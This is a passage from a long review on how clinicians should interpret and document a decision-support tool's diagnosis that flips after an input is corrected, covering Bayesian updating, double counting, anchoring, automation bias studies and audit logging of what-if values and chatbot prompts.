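An explanation can be easy to understand and still fail to help. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support tools. As Lu describes the task in *Clinical decision support*, participants confirmed or rejected prescriptions in a mock-up that resembled their usual software. For each prescription, they saw the patient's profile and a correct or incorrect AI recommendation, with one of four types of explanation or none.

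According to the summary in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), participants found counterfactuals and examples of similar patients easier to understand than the other explanations. They were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

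This need not contradict Lee and Chew, who compared a counterfactual plus an attribution with an attribution alone and had no condition without an explanation. Any explanation might make clinicians readier to accept an output, but a counterfactual might do so less than an attribution. The summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues also does not break down the errors by type of explanation, so counterfactuals may have led to more or fewer errors than other explanations.

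Earlier work by Naiseh's team suggests why clinicians miss errors that an explanation might reveal. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the team interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists and found that some skipped explanations because they delayed the decision or seemed redundant or too complex. Others misunderstood the explanations or looked to them to confirm what they already thought. A doctor who wants to keep a diagnosis could easily misuse a counterfactual this way, noticing that three inputs would have to change but overlooking how tiny each change is.

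### Clinicians who chose the hypothetical test

Sheng and colleagues write that users of SepsisLab can choose a missing test and set its value, but Zhang and colleagues write that the algorithm supplies the possible values. It assumes that missing results follow a bell curve and draws 500 results for the selected test. For each one, it repeatedly fills in the other missing tests and measures how widely the predictions vary. The average of those 500 measurements is the uncertainty expected to remain after the test, and the program recommends the tests that would reduce uncertainty most.

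The method worked well on stored hospital records. Zhang and colleagues hid all the laboratory results, then restored the 9.6% that the program selected. They measured performance by the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient with sepsis than to one without. This rose from 79% with no laboratory results to 89% with the selected ones, close to the 90% that the model achieved with all of them. The experiment shows that the program can select informative tests, but no clinician took part.

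The clinicians wanted this kind of help because they found a prediction alone of little use. All six told Zhang and colleagues that they ignored the existing Epic sepsis score. One emergency physician estimated that its alerts came three to four hours after the staff's own diagnosis, when she was already treating the patient. One clinician was not sure that a risk score of 10% or 90% would change the decision. If many clinicians feel the same way, a change in such a tool's diagnosis will often have no effect on their decisions, however large the change in probability.

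The same six clinicians then tried SepsisLab on data from ten patients, five of whom turned out to have sepsis. All six said they would use its test recommendations. Two said that seeing the effect of a possible result helped them understand what the model was doing, and one said it would be useful to be told that a high lactate had raised the score and that repeating the test would narrow the prediction. Another warned against giving too much information at once and suggested presenting it in steps.

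This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers recruited the clinicians through their own contacts, each session lasted about half an hour, and participants may have been polite because the prototype's makers were interviewing them. Some of the enthusiasm could also lead a hospital to do more tests without making better decisions. One physician said he would simply order whatever tests the model needed, but a result that reduces a model's uncertainty does not always affect treatment.

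A clinician could also mistake a hypothetical result for a forecast. One physician described a score of 5 that would become 15 with the suggested result and then perhaps 25 or 30 over the following hours, and found this more meaningful than a single score. But considering a test does not change the patient's risk. Suppose a patient's risk is 20%, and one in four similar patients has a high lactate. If a high result would raise the risk to 50%, a normal result must lower it to 10%, because the weighted average must equal the current 20% (0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10). A display that shows only the rise to 50% would make the patient look worse before the test is done. It should show the risk after each result and how likely each result is.

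### Designing the display

Much of the advice on designing such displays comes from published prototypes and clinicians' opinions, and little of it comes from measuring the diagnoses clinicians make. Sheng and colleagues collected design patterns from 43 papers and discussed them with 12 health professionals. One pattern is to withhold the prediction until the clinician has entered a judgment. Nine of the 12 thought this might help novices in particular, but three said that an urgent warning, such as a high risk of sepsis, should appear immediately.

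Lee and Chew's results suggest that recording a judgment first is not enough, because their participants did so in both conditions and wrong outputs still lowered their performance. Recording a judgment could still help after a flip. If the doctor had written down "probably embolism, about 30%" before seeing either Wells label, they could compare both labels with that estimate, and would find it harder to believe afterwards that they had agreed with the second label all along.

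In *Designing for Complementarity*, Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) argue that a diagnostic tool should not recommend a diagnosis. In their design for thyroid disease, the clinician chooses which hypotheses to explore, and the tool shows the influential features, similar cases and changes that would lead to a different result. They developed the idea with eight people, two of them clinicians. This approach would reduce the influence of a changed diagnosis on clinicians, but it would also remove the warning that a recommended diagnosis gives a doctor who has not thought of the disease.

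A what-if display should also help users avoid the unrealistic combinations that Sheng and colleagues warn about. It could adjust related measurements together, or warn the user when few patients have had a similar combination. Sheng and colleagues describe a simpler aid, which plots the average prediction at each value of one input above a bar chart of how many patients in the data had that value. An oncologist they interviewed said they would trust the tool less where there were few patients, but two kidney specialists doubted that users without some knowledge of AI could interpret the charts. The curve would also show a sudden jump at a cut-off. But because it averages over many patients, it may not match how an individual patient's risk would change.

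If the tool showed the probability beside the label, clinicians could see how far a counterfactual moves the prediction. Many of the prototypes that Sheng and colleagues reviewed display the model's confidence next to its prediction, and one obstetrician compared this to colleagues who give an opinion and say how sure they are. That confidence may still be too high if equally good versions of the model disagree about the patient. The display could also compare the change needed to reverse the label with normal measurement error. For example, "A pulse two beats lower would reverse this label, and two counts of the same pulse often differ by more than that" would be more informative than either fact alone.

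Sheng and colleagues recommend hiding explanations until clinicians ask for them, typically after disagreeing with the tool. This saves time and avoids overloading them. But a clinician who agrees with a wrong output has no reason to open the explanation, even though it might help most then. It would be sensible for the tool to open the explanation automatically when its diagnosis flips, because at least one of the two diagnoses must conflict with the clinician's own or leave it less certain.

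Whatever the format, designers need to make clear that the changes show what would alter the prediction, not how to treat the patient. In Brown and colleagues' example, a lower oxygen supply was one of the changes that would have moved the patient out of the high-risk group. The model had learned that patients on more oxygen tend to be sicker, so turning the oxygen down would improve the score and could harm the patient. Clinicians may confuse changes in the prediction with the effects of treatment. One kidney specialist told Sheng and colleagues that he could use what-if analysis to see how different drugs and doses would affect a patient's blood pressure, but only a model designed to estimate treatment effects could do that reliably.

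### A flip that the clinician causes

None of these clinicians had corrected a value in the record. Even in Lee and Chew's study, which measured decisions, a program chose the alternative values and the network's actual output stayed the same. A doctor who has just counted a patient's pulse again may respond differently, because the new value is evidence about the patient and the doctor collected it personally.

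Researchers could use the two versions of the Wells score to test the effect of the labels. They could randomly assign doctors to the two-level or the three-level score, give them all the same patient, and have them enter a pulse of 102 and then change it to 98. The total would fall from 4.5 to 3 in both groups, but the label would change from "likely" to "unlikely" on the two-level score and stay at "moderate" on the three-level score. Any average difference between the groups in how far doctors revised their own estimates of the chance of embolism would therefore come from the labels. Their choice of test would be a less useful measure, because the two versions recommend different tests at 4.5 points.

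## Deciding whether to keep or change the diagnosis

The doctor now has a reliable pulse reading, an idea of how far the probability moved, and a view on whether such a small change should matter. The doctor must still decide whether to keep embolism as the working diagnosis. Probability theory gives an exact rule for revising an estimate after a correction, but in experiments physicians depart from it, sometimes reacting too little to evidence and sometimes too much.

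### Replacing the old finding

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds of a disease by the likelihood ratio of each new finding. If a finding turns out to be wrong, the doctor has to undo its effect before adding the correct one:

revised odds = current odds ÷ ratio for the old finding × ratio for the correct finding

Suppose that the doctor put the chance of embolism at 30% before considering heart rate, and that a fast rate multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a normal rate by 0.75.

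| Step | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering the pulse | 0.43 | 30% |
| Add the fast pulse (× 1.5) | 0.64 | 39% |
| Remove the fast pulse (÷ 1.5) | 0.43 | 30% |
| Add the normal pulse (× 0.75) | 0.32 | 24% |

The correction should therefore lower the probability from 39% to 24%. A doctor who forgets to remove the old finding multiplies the odds of 0.64 by 0.75 and gets 33%, as if the patient had a fast pulse and a normal pulse at once. This mistake is easy to make because the doctor's estimate still includes the wrong reading after it has disappeared from the screen. The surest way to avoid it is to start again from the 30%.

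These ratios describe an average fast pulse and an average normal one, so they suit a correction from 130 to 75, for example. They are wrong for a correction from 102 to 98, because two pulses so close together must have nearly the same ratio. If 102 multiplied the odds by 1.05 and 98 by 0.98 (invented figures), the probability would only fall from 31% to 30%. If a doctor applies the ratios for "fast" and "normal" to readings just above and below 100, their estimate will jump as suddenly as the Wells score does.

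The doctor should divide out the old finding only if that finding was wrong. If both readings are valid counts of a steady pulse, the doctor should average them and use one ratio for the result, since multiplying in a ratio for each would count the same evidence twice. If the pulse has really fallen, perhaps after a painkiller, the earlier fast pulse is still evidence, so the doctor should consider how common a fast pulse followed by a slower one is in people with and without an embolism.

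### Why the new label is not a second opinion

After the doctor has lowered the estimate to 24%, the label's change to "unlikely" is not a reason to lower it again. The label changed only because of the pulse, which the doctor has already counted, and the other items in the score were known all along. In the Dutch outpatient data described earlier, an "unlikely" label multiplied the odds of embolism by about 0.54. A doctor tempted to apply that ratio here would lower the estimate from 24% to 15% by counting the same findings twice.

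The tool may still weigh the inputs better than the doctor does, because its developers studied more patients with the disease than most doctors will see. A doctor who believes this can replace their own estimate with the tool's, then adjust it for anything the tool leaves out. Multiplying the two estimates together would be a mistake, because it would count the same inputs twice. If the tool draws on old records that the doctor has not read, however, part of its output is new information.

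Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested whether physicians allow for this kind of overlap. They gave 372 Danish general practitioners descriptions of invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. In one part of the experiment, physicians saw two results for each patient, which always agreed: an on-the-spot urine dipstick test and a hypothetical AI tool's prediction of whether a laboratory would later confirm an infection. The researchers told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and repeated this on every decision screen. They told the others that it had not.

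According to Bayes' rule, physicians who knew about the overlap should have changed their estimates by an average of 7.3 percentage points less than those who did not. But the two groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any difference larger than about three points.

Ignoring the overlap distorted physicians' estimates more when the results were positive. Assuming that the AI made full use of the dipstick, two positive results should have multiplied the odds of infection by about 2.4, but physicians who knew about the overlap multiplied them by about 3.1. After two negative results, they should have divided the odds by about 4.7 but divided them by only about 4.1. Physicians were generally reluctant to lower their estimates, and ignoring the overlap apparently offset part of that reluctance.

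The overlap also affected treatment. Huang and colleagues compared similar cases in which the same physicians first saw a positive AI result alone, and then a positive AI result with the dipstick result that the AI had already used. Antibiotic prescriptions almost doubled when the dipstick result was shown too. Fewer than 30% of the physicians said they could read a dipstick better than the AI, and excluding them did not change the estimates, so that belief does not seem to explain the increase.

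This is good evidence that a warning about double counting is not enough to prevent it, although the paper is preliminary and the patients were hypothetical. The physicians received both results together, and the tool's advice never changed during a case. A changed diagnosis might make the overlap easier to notice, because the doctor has just entered the number that caused the change, or harder, because the change seems like new information.

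### Good reasons to keep it and good reasons to change it

The doctor can reasonably keep embolism as the working diagnosis because of evidence the tool does not use. The Wells score, for example, does not include blood pressure, oxygen level or an ultrasound of the heart. If a correction would lower the estimate from 39% to 24%, the doctor needs another finding that doubles the odds to keep it at 39%. That finding must not have contributed to the original 30%.

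This test is harder to apply to the Wells score than it looks, because the score includes the doctor's own opinion as an item. If a doctor gave the 3 points for that item partly because of a worrying ultrasound, the ultrasound is already counted in the total, so the doctor can't also use it as a reason to overrule the total.

Clinicians can also reasonably keep the diagnosis if measurement error or variation between the tool's runs could explain the change. A diagnosis can also become less probable and still be the most likely one. For example, pneumonia raises the heart rate too, so a normal pulse makes both pneumonia and embolism less likely, and the probability of embolism could fall to 24% and still be higher than that of any other diagnosis.

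Doctors have the strongest reason to change a diagnosis when it depended on the value that proved wrong. If a D-dimer result is corrected from positive to negative, much of the evidence for embolism is gone, and a doctor who still favours embolism should be able to name what supports it now. Sometimes the leading diagnosis stays the same but its probability crosses the treatment threshold. The doctor should then change the treatment but not the diagnosis.

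Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the doctor can test the decision by imagining that the correct reading had come first. If they would not have chosen embolism in that case, the discarded reading is still influencing the diagnosis.

### Anchoring on the first impression

Anchoring means staying too close to a starting value. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* attributes the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and notes that even a random number can act as an anchor. In medicine the anchor may be a triage label, an early test result or a colleague's first impression. Confirmation bias is a different fault, in which people search for or interpret evidence in ways that support what they already believe.

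Anchoring and confirmation bias call for different remedies after a flip. A doctor who accepts the pulse of 98 but stays too close to 39% has anchored, and should recalculate from the 30%. A doctor who doubts the nurse's counting only because the result is inconvenient shows confirmation bias, and would do better to decide in advance how many readings to take. The final estimate may not be enough to identify the mistake, because a doctor who anchors could stop at 33%, the same figure a doctor would reach by forgetting to remove the old finding.

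Anchors can be useful too. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* points out that researchers can give clinicians a reliable base rate, the frequency of the disease among similar patients, as a starting point. The first Wells label is a poor anchor because it rests on a reading the doctor no longer believes.

*Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives an example of anchoring on something irrelevant. In the area of an emergency department for milder cases, doctors may send home patients they would have admitted in the area for serious cases. The location does carry some information, since a triage nurse chose it, but the doctor's own examination should usually outweigh it.

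Much of the evidence on anchoring in practice is weaker than one might expect for such a well-known bias. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency care, lists three studies that reported it. Two were qualitative, one about blood transfusion for injured patients and the other about end-of-life decisions for elderly people. The third used a registry of patients who went to an ordinary ward and then needed intensive care within 48 hours. Among those whose diagnosis had changed, anchoring was the most prominent bias in 2019. Because the registry covered only patients who got worse, it cannot show how often doctors kept to a first impression and were right.

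Huang and colleagues found some evidence against a general tendency to anchor. In another part of their experiment, physicians estimated the chance of infection, saw a single dipstick result and estimated again. On average, they revised their estimates by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, and if anything slightly more. The physicians knew this test well, had just read its accuracy and had no reason to defend their first estimate of an imaginary patient. A doctor who has already told a patient's family that embolism is likely might find it harder to change that judgment.

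*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which researchers varied whether physicians saw correct or incorrect suggestions first. The order made no difference to how readily the physicians accepted later suggestions. However, the experiment used a series of suggestions, and a doctor who gets two conflicting answers about one patient may react differently.

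### How far clinicians move towards a tool's advice

Researchers often measure the influence of advice with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A doctor who starts at 40%, sees advice of 80% and ends at 60% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely.

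Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, used this measure with 28 health workers, of whom 20 were nurses and only five were doctors. Participants read a patient's history and estimated the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw an AI prediction and estimated again. Each participant did this for two patients, and for one of them the prediction came with an explanation that marked the conditions behind it and missing conditions that would have changed it.

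Without the explanation, the median weight of advice was 0, so at least half the participants ignored the prediction. The median was 0.31 with the explanation, which would have moved a typical participant from 40% to about 59%.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a participant relied on the tool too little. The tool predicted only whether a heart attack would happen, so Panigutti and colleagues treated every prediction as advice of 100%. A participant who thought such predictions were right 70% of the time could sensibly raise their estimate from 40% to 70%, but would score only 0.5. Every prediction was also correct, and none changed during a case, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation would have made participants equally ready to follow a mistake. Many participants disliked the explanation even though it influenced them. One doctor complained that it made the decision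 "more of a lengthy and arduous process".

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) found much more reliance among ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who estimated how far a pregnancy had advanced from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the model's training data. Their average weight of advice was 0.65 with the estimate and 0.71 with the explanation added, a difference that chance could easily explain.

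The advice reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 with the explanation. But the model's own average error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better still by copying its estimates. Nicolson and colleagues defined over-reliance as relying on the model when it was less accurate than the participant, and under-reliance as not relying on it when it was more accurate. With explanations, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance.

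Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. Two agreed with the model every time, while another agreed with it for only 29% of images without explanations and 37% with them. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. The task was unusual because sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye. The model's estimates also never changed while a clinician was considering them.

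Huang and colleagues varied only the source of the advice, telling some physicians that a result came from a dipstick and others that it came from the AI, and stating the same accuracy for both. Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after seeing the dipstick result and 10.9 after seeing the AI result, or 41% less. Much of the gap came from physicians who practically ignored the AI. About 34% of those who saw the AI result changed their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick result. Again, each patient had one result, which did not change.

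Physicians also gave positive and negative AI results equal weight, although the tool's stated accuracy made a negative result more informative. For a patient with a 30% chance of infection, a negative result should have lowered the chance to 12.5%. At the average weight physicians gave it, the chance would have fallen only to about 19%. They accounted for the same difference correctly with the dipstick, and Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training had taught them a rule for that test. If so, doctors may lower their estimate too little when an unfamiliar tool changes from "likely" to "unlikely", even when the change reflects good evidence.

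### When the advice is wrong

Experiments with deliberate errors show that clinicians can trust tools too much, although the evidence discussed so far might suggest that they trust them too little. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of physicians in Pakistan who could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions while diagnosing six written cases. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

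*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received the original suggestions scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, they must have lowered scores in the flawed cases by about 28 percentage points.

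Both groups had AI suggestions, so the trial doesn't show how either would have done without them. The trial also gave physicians only one set of suggestions per case and did not revise them. The model is now old, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends more on how well physicians detect a plausible mistake than on how good the model was.

Errors by simpler tools have affected real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm or anti-clotting drugs. Clinicians did not accept the reading in the remaining cases, so they were mostly not following the computer blindly.

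Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians who had the model may have relied on it too little, or they may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

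*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a recent experiment that is closer to the case of a tool whose diagnosis changes. Physicians spoke with simulated patients while an AI produced suggestions, before the physicians had finished gathering information. The researchers also reported a sign of over-reliance here. But new suggestions in such a consultation follow new facts from the patient, so a physician has less reason to ask what went wrong with the earlier suggestions than after a data entry is corrected.

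### Outcomes that contradict the tool

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether repeated experience teaches physicians when a tool is wrong. In two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, participants treated 60 imaginary patients for an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

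| | Drug helps everyone equally | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

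In both experiments, physicians rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients the AI had labeled highly sensitive. Only the first experiment measured physicians' views of AI, and those who considered the AI more reliable, or had a more positive attitude towards AI in general, were no more likely to follow its labels.

The labels influenced what evidence physicians collected as well as how they interpreted it. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so saw what happened to only three without it, far too few to judge the drug's effect. Similarly, a doctor who accepts a new "unlikely" label and orders no further tests may never learn that the patient had an embolism.

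An individual physician's belief in the labels was more reasonable than the averages suggest. If each recovery was random, with about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the recovery rates would differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time. Such differences should cancel out across a hundred physicians, but the average ratings still favoured the labels, so the labels did affect judgment. Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since participants knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the system.

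The decisions were about treatment, and each patient's label stayed fixed. The contradiction built up slowly over many patients, whereas when a tool's diagnosis flips, the doctor sees two conflicting answers within a minute. That should make it easier to notice that something is wrong, but the doctor can't tell from the flip alone which answer to believe.

### Two errors that can hide each other

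A doctor can react too little to a corrected finding and too much to the label it produces. If a corrected pulse changes the label to "unlikely", underreacting to the pulse makes the doctor's estimate of the chance of embolism too high, while overreacting to the label makes it too low. The two errors can offset each other and produce a reasonable estimate.

In this example, a doctor starts at 39% and gives the corrected pulse half the weight it deserves. Likelihood ratios multiply, so giving one half weight means taking its square root. The doctor also treats the new label as independent evidence and gives it half weight. The table uses the same ratios as before, 0.5 for a pulse corrected from fast to normal and 0.54 for the label.

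| What happens | Correct estimate | This doctor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real correction, label changes | 24% | 25% |
| Real correction, label stays the same | 24% | 31% |
| Trivial correction, label changes | 39% | 32% |

The doctor looks like an excellent reasoner in the top row. The errors appear only when the label no longer matches the evidence, as would happen if the hospital switched to the three-level Wells score or if a pulse of 102 became 98. Researchers who study flips therefore need cases where the label matches the evidence and cases where it doesn't, and they need to measure more than whether the final diagnosis was right.

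The experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that this combination is realistic. Physicians gave the AI's negative results too little weight when the AI was their only source of information, but they counted the dipstick result twice when the AI's prediction already took it into account. A doctor can make both mistakes without generally trusting or distrusting the AI.

### Experience, confidence and seeing the tool first

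Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
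|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only with a reliable tool would not have learned which groups were more easily misled by a wrong suggestion. Even the very experienced readers misread most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestion for each mammogram stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing it change would have made readers more cautious.

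*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports a similar pattern in primary care, where experienced physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students did. One of the researchers suggests that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation itself as evidence. A junior doctor who asks a language model why its diagnosis changed could therefore become more convinced without being better informed.

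Huang and colleagues found no systematic link between a physician's age and whether they took any notice of the AI. Physicians who took notice of it were more likely to work in clinics that already used video consultations and email heavily. *Do as AI say*, which also reports varied responses among physicians, suggests showing clinicians a set of test cases that reveal a tool's strengths and weaknesses before they use it. If small changes in patient data often change the tool's diagnosis, the set should include patients just above and just below a cut-off.

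Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone is relying on a tool appropriately. In the ultrasound study, explanations made clinicians slightly more confident, but their rate of appropriate reliance did not clearly improve. In the heart-attack study, explanations changed estimates but not confidence. Yet of the 140 studies that Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those did so mainly through participants' own reports rather than their behavior.

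Physicians disagree about when to consult the tool. In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, some who had tried a decision-support system used its recommendation as a starting point, while many preferred to finish their own assessment and then use the system to question it. When they could no longer follow the reasoning behind a recommendation, they often went back to their own judgment. A doctor who does this after an unexplained change in the tool's diagnosis is ignoring both the old diagnosis and the new one, which is sensible if the change was noise but risky if it was a real correction.

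The experiments can't show how much it helps clinicians to make their own judgment before seeing the tool's output. Physicians in the study by Huang and colleagues gave their own estimate first, and a third of them barely changed it. Physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues saw the label first, and most followed it, but the tasks in the two studies were too different for a fair comparison. Lee and Chew's therapists also judged first, and they still did worse after seeing wrong outputs.

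Once the tool's diagnosis has changed, judging first means judging before seeing either diagnosis. An opinion the doctor forms between the two may already have been influenced by the first, so the estimate to return to is the one made before both.

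## Recording the revision and the reason for the decision

If the doctor's note contains only "Wells 3, D-dimer sent", nobody who reads it a year later can tell that the score was 4.5 a few minutes earlier. This matters most if the patient turns out to have had an embolism, because a reviewer will want to know whether the doctor noticed the change and how they interpreted it. The doctor's memory is a poor substitute for a full note, since people who know how a case ended tend to misremember how sure they were beforehand.

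The reviewer needs both pulse readings with their times, who changed the value, and why. They also need the tool's version, both of its results, the doctor's own estimate before and after, and why the doctor kept or changed the diagnosis. It is easy to record only one of these reasons. A note such as "Nurse recounted the pulse" explains why the input changed, but not why the doctor ordered a blood test instead of a scan.

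An entry for the running case might look like this (the times, the two extra counts and the version number are invented):

> 14.20. The patient has sudden breathlessness. Before using the calculator, I thought embolism was the most likely diagnosis, at about 30%. The monitor showed a pulse of 102 at 14.05, which gave a Wells score of 4.5, "likely". A nurse counted 98 on a routine round at 14.15, with no treatment in between. Changing only the pulse lowered the score to 3, "unlikely". Two further counts, a number fixed beforehand, were 97 and 99. The average of all four readings is 99, so I am using the score of 3. My estimate is still about 30%, because such a small difference in pulse means little, and embolism remains the working diagnosis. The plan is to do a D-dimer first, then CT if it is positive. A negative D-dimer would leave a risk of about 1.6%, below our 2% limit. I used version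 2.1 of the calculator, with the two-level Wells score ("likely" above 4).

The 1.6% comes from applying the accuracy of the Christopher study's D-dimer tests to the doctor's 30% estimate. One weakness of the entry is that the doctor does not explain this estimate, although only about 17% of the Dutch outpatients with similar scores had an embolism. But a reviewer can see the difference and ask about it, which the four-word note would not allow.

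### What an audit log captures

Some of this information may already be in the audit log, where record software automatically lists who did what and when. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria that such software must meet to be certified. ONC's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024) requires that the log be on by default and that only a limited set of users can turn it off. The software must also be unable to change or delete log entries, and able to detect whether anyone has altered them.

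CDC's *eCR Viewer*, the documentation for a program that displays public health case reports, lists what the log must include, including the patient, the user, the type of action, the exact time of access and, if different, the time the data refer to. Such a log would therefore show both times for the nurse who backdated the emptying of a catheter bag. ONC also requires enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct the sequence of changes to a patient's chart. If the doctor replaced 102 with 98, a reviewer should be able to find out when.

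| What the reviewer needs | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| Both pulse readings, their times and who made the change | Audit log, if the change was made in the chart |
| Both Wells results | The tool's own log, if it keeps superseded results |
| Tool version and cut-off | The tool's own log or the supplier's release history |
| Reason for changing the pulse | The doctor's note |
| Doctor's estimate before and after | The doctor's note |
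| Reason for the decision | The doctor's note |

Better software could fill in the first three rows every time, but the last three depend on the doctor. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that current logs for AI in general typically hold inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, whereas many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from how people exercised oversight. Even a perfect log of the two Wells results would not show whether the doctor weighed them for five minutes or never noticed that the label had changed.

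### Hypothetical values and repeated prompts

Many revisions are never recorded in the chart. A doctor using a calculator on a public website can enter 102, then 98, and neither value will appear in the hospital's record. Even inside the record software, a what-if analysis doesn't change the patient's data, so a log of changes to the chart need not include it. Certified software must log queries, but "query" most naturally means a search of patient records, not the entry of a hypothetical lactate value.

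Language models widen the gap, because doctors often use them in a separate window. ONC requires certified software to track actions that a user starts within the software's own interface, but treats Microsoft Windows' copy and paste functions as outside the scope of certification. A doctor could copy a case description into a chatbot, change one finding, ask again and paste the second answer into the notes. The hospital's log might then show the new text but not its source.

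If an answer wasn't recorded, a reviewer cannot recover it by asking the same question later, because the model may respond differently to identical text or the supplier may have replaced the model. A useful record therefore has to contain the exact patient description, everything earlier in the conversation, the model's version and the answer as the doctor saw it.

The record should also include how many times the doctor ran the model. Suppose a model lists embolism first in 30% of runs on the same description (an invented figure). A doctor who runs it up to five times has an 83% chance of seeing embolism listed first at least once. If the notes contain only that answer, a reviewer will think the model supported embolism, when it usually lists another diagnosis first.

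### Whether to log every trial

The simplest remedy would be to store every value and prompt that a clinician tries. These records would expose selective reporting and show a hospital which of its tools change their answers after trivial revisions. They would also give researchers evidence they lack on how often clinicians revise an input after seeing a diagnosis, and what those clinicians order next.

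Recording a revision and the reason for it takes time. The sample entry has about 105 words, so a doctor who types 40 words a minute would need more than two and a half minutes to write it, or about 26 minutes for ten such patients in a shift. Storing values automatically takes none of the doctor's time, but giving a reason after each one does. Compulsory reasons may also be worthless, since the physician quoted earlier admitted that people invent data when a pop-up requires it.

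A complete log might also discourage good questions. Doctors who expect a supervisor to read every prompt may avoid asking questions that make them look ignorant or testing a diagnosis they would be embarrassed to suggest. Each stored prompt can contain a full description of the patient, so the log adds to the confidential data that must be protected.

Careful behaviour can also look suspicious in a log. The doctor might enter pulses of 90, 95, 100, 101, 110 and 150 to find the cut-off in the Wells calculator, which would rate embolism "unlikely" for the first three and "likely" for the rest. Someone who sees only six pulse values for one patient within a minute could reasonably conclude that the doctor was looking for a value that would justify a scan.

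A sensible compromise is to store trials automatically, label hypothetical values when the user enters them, and ask for a reason only when a revision changes the chart or the next step in care. In the running case, the doctor would explain the change from 102 to 98 but not the six test values. Hospitals should also tell staff who can read the stored trials and for what purpose. Staff may still have some worries, because a hospital's promise may not bind a court.

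### The European Union's AI Act

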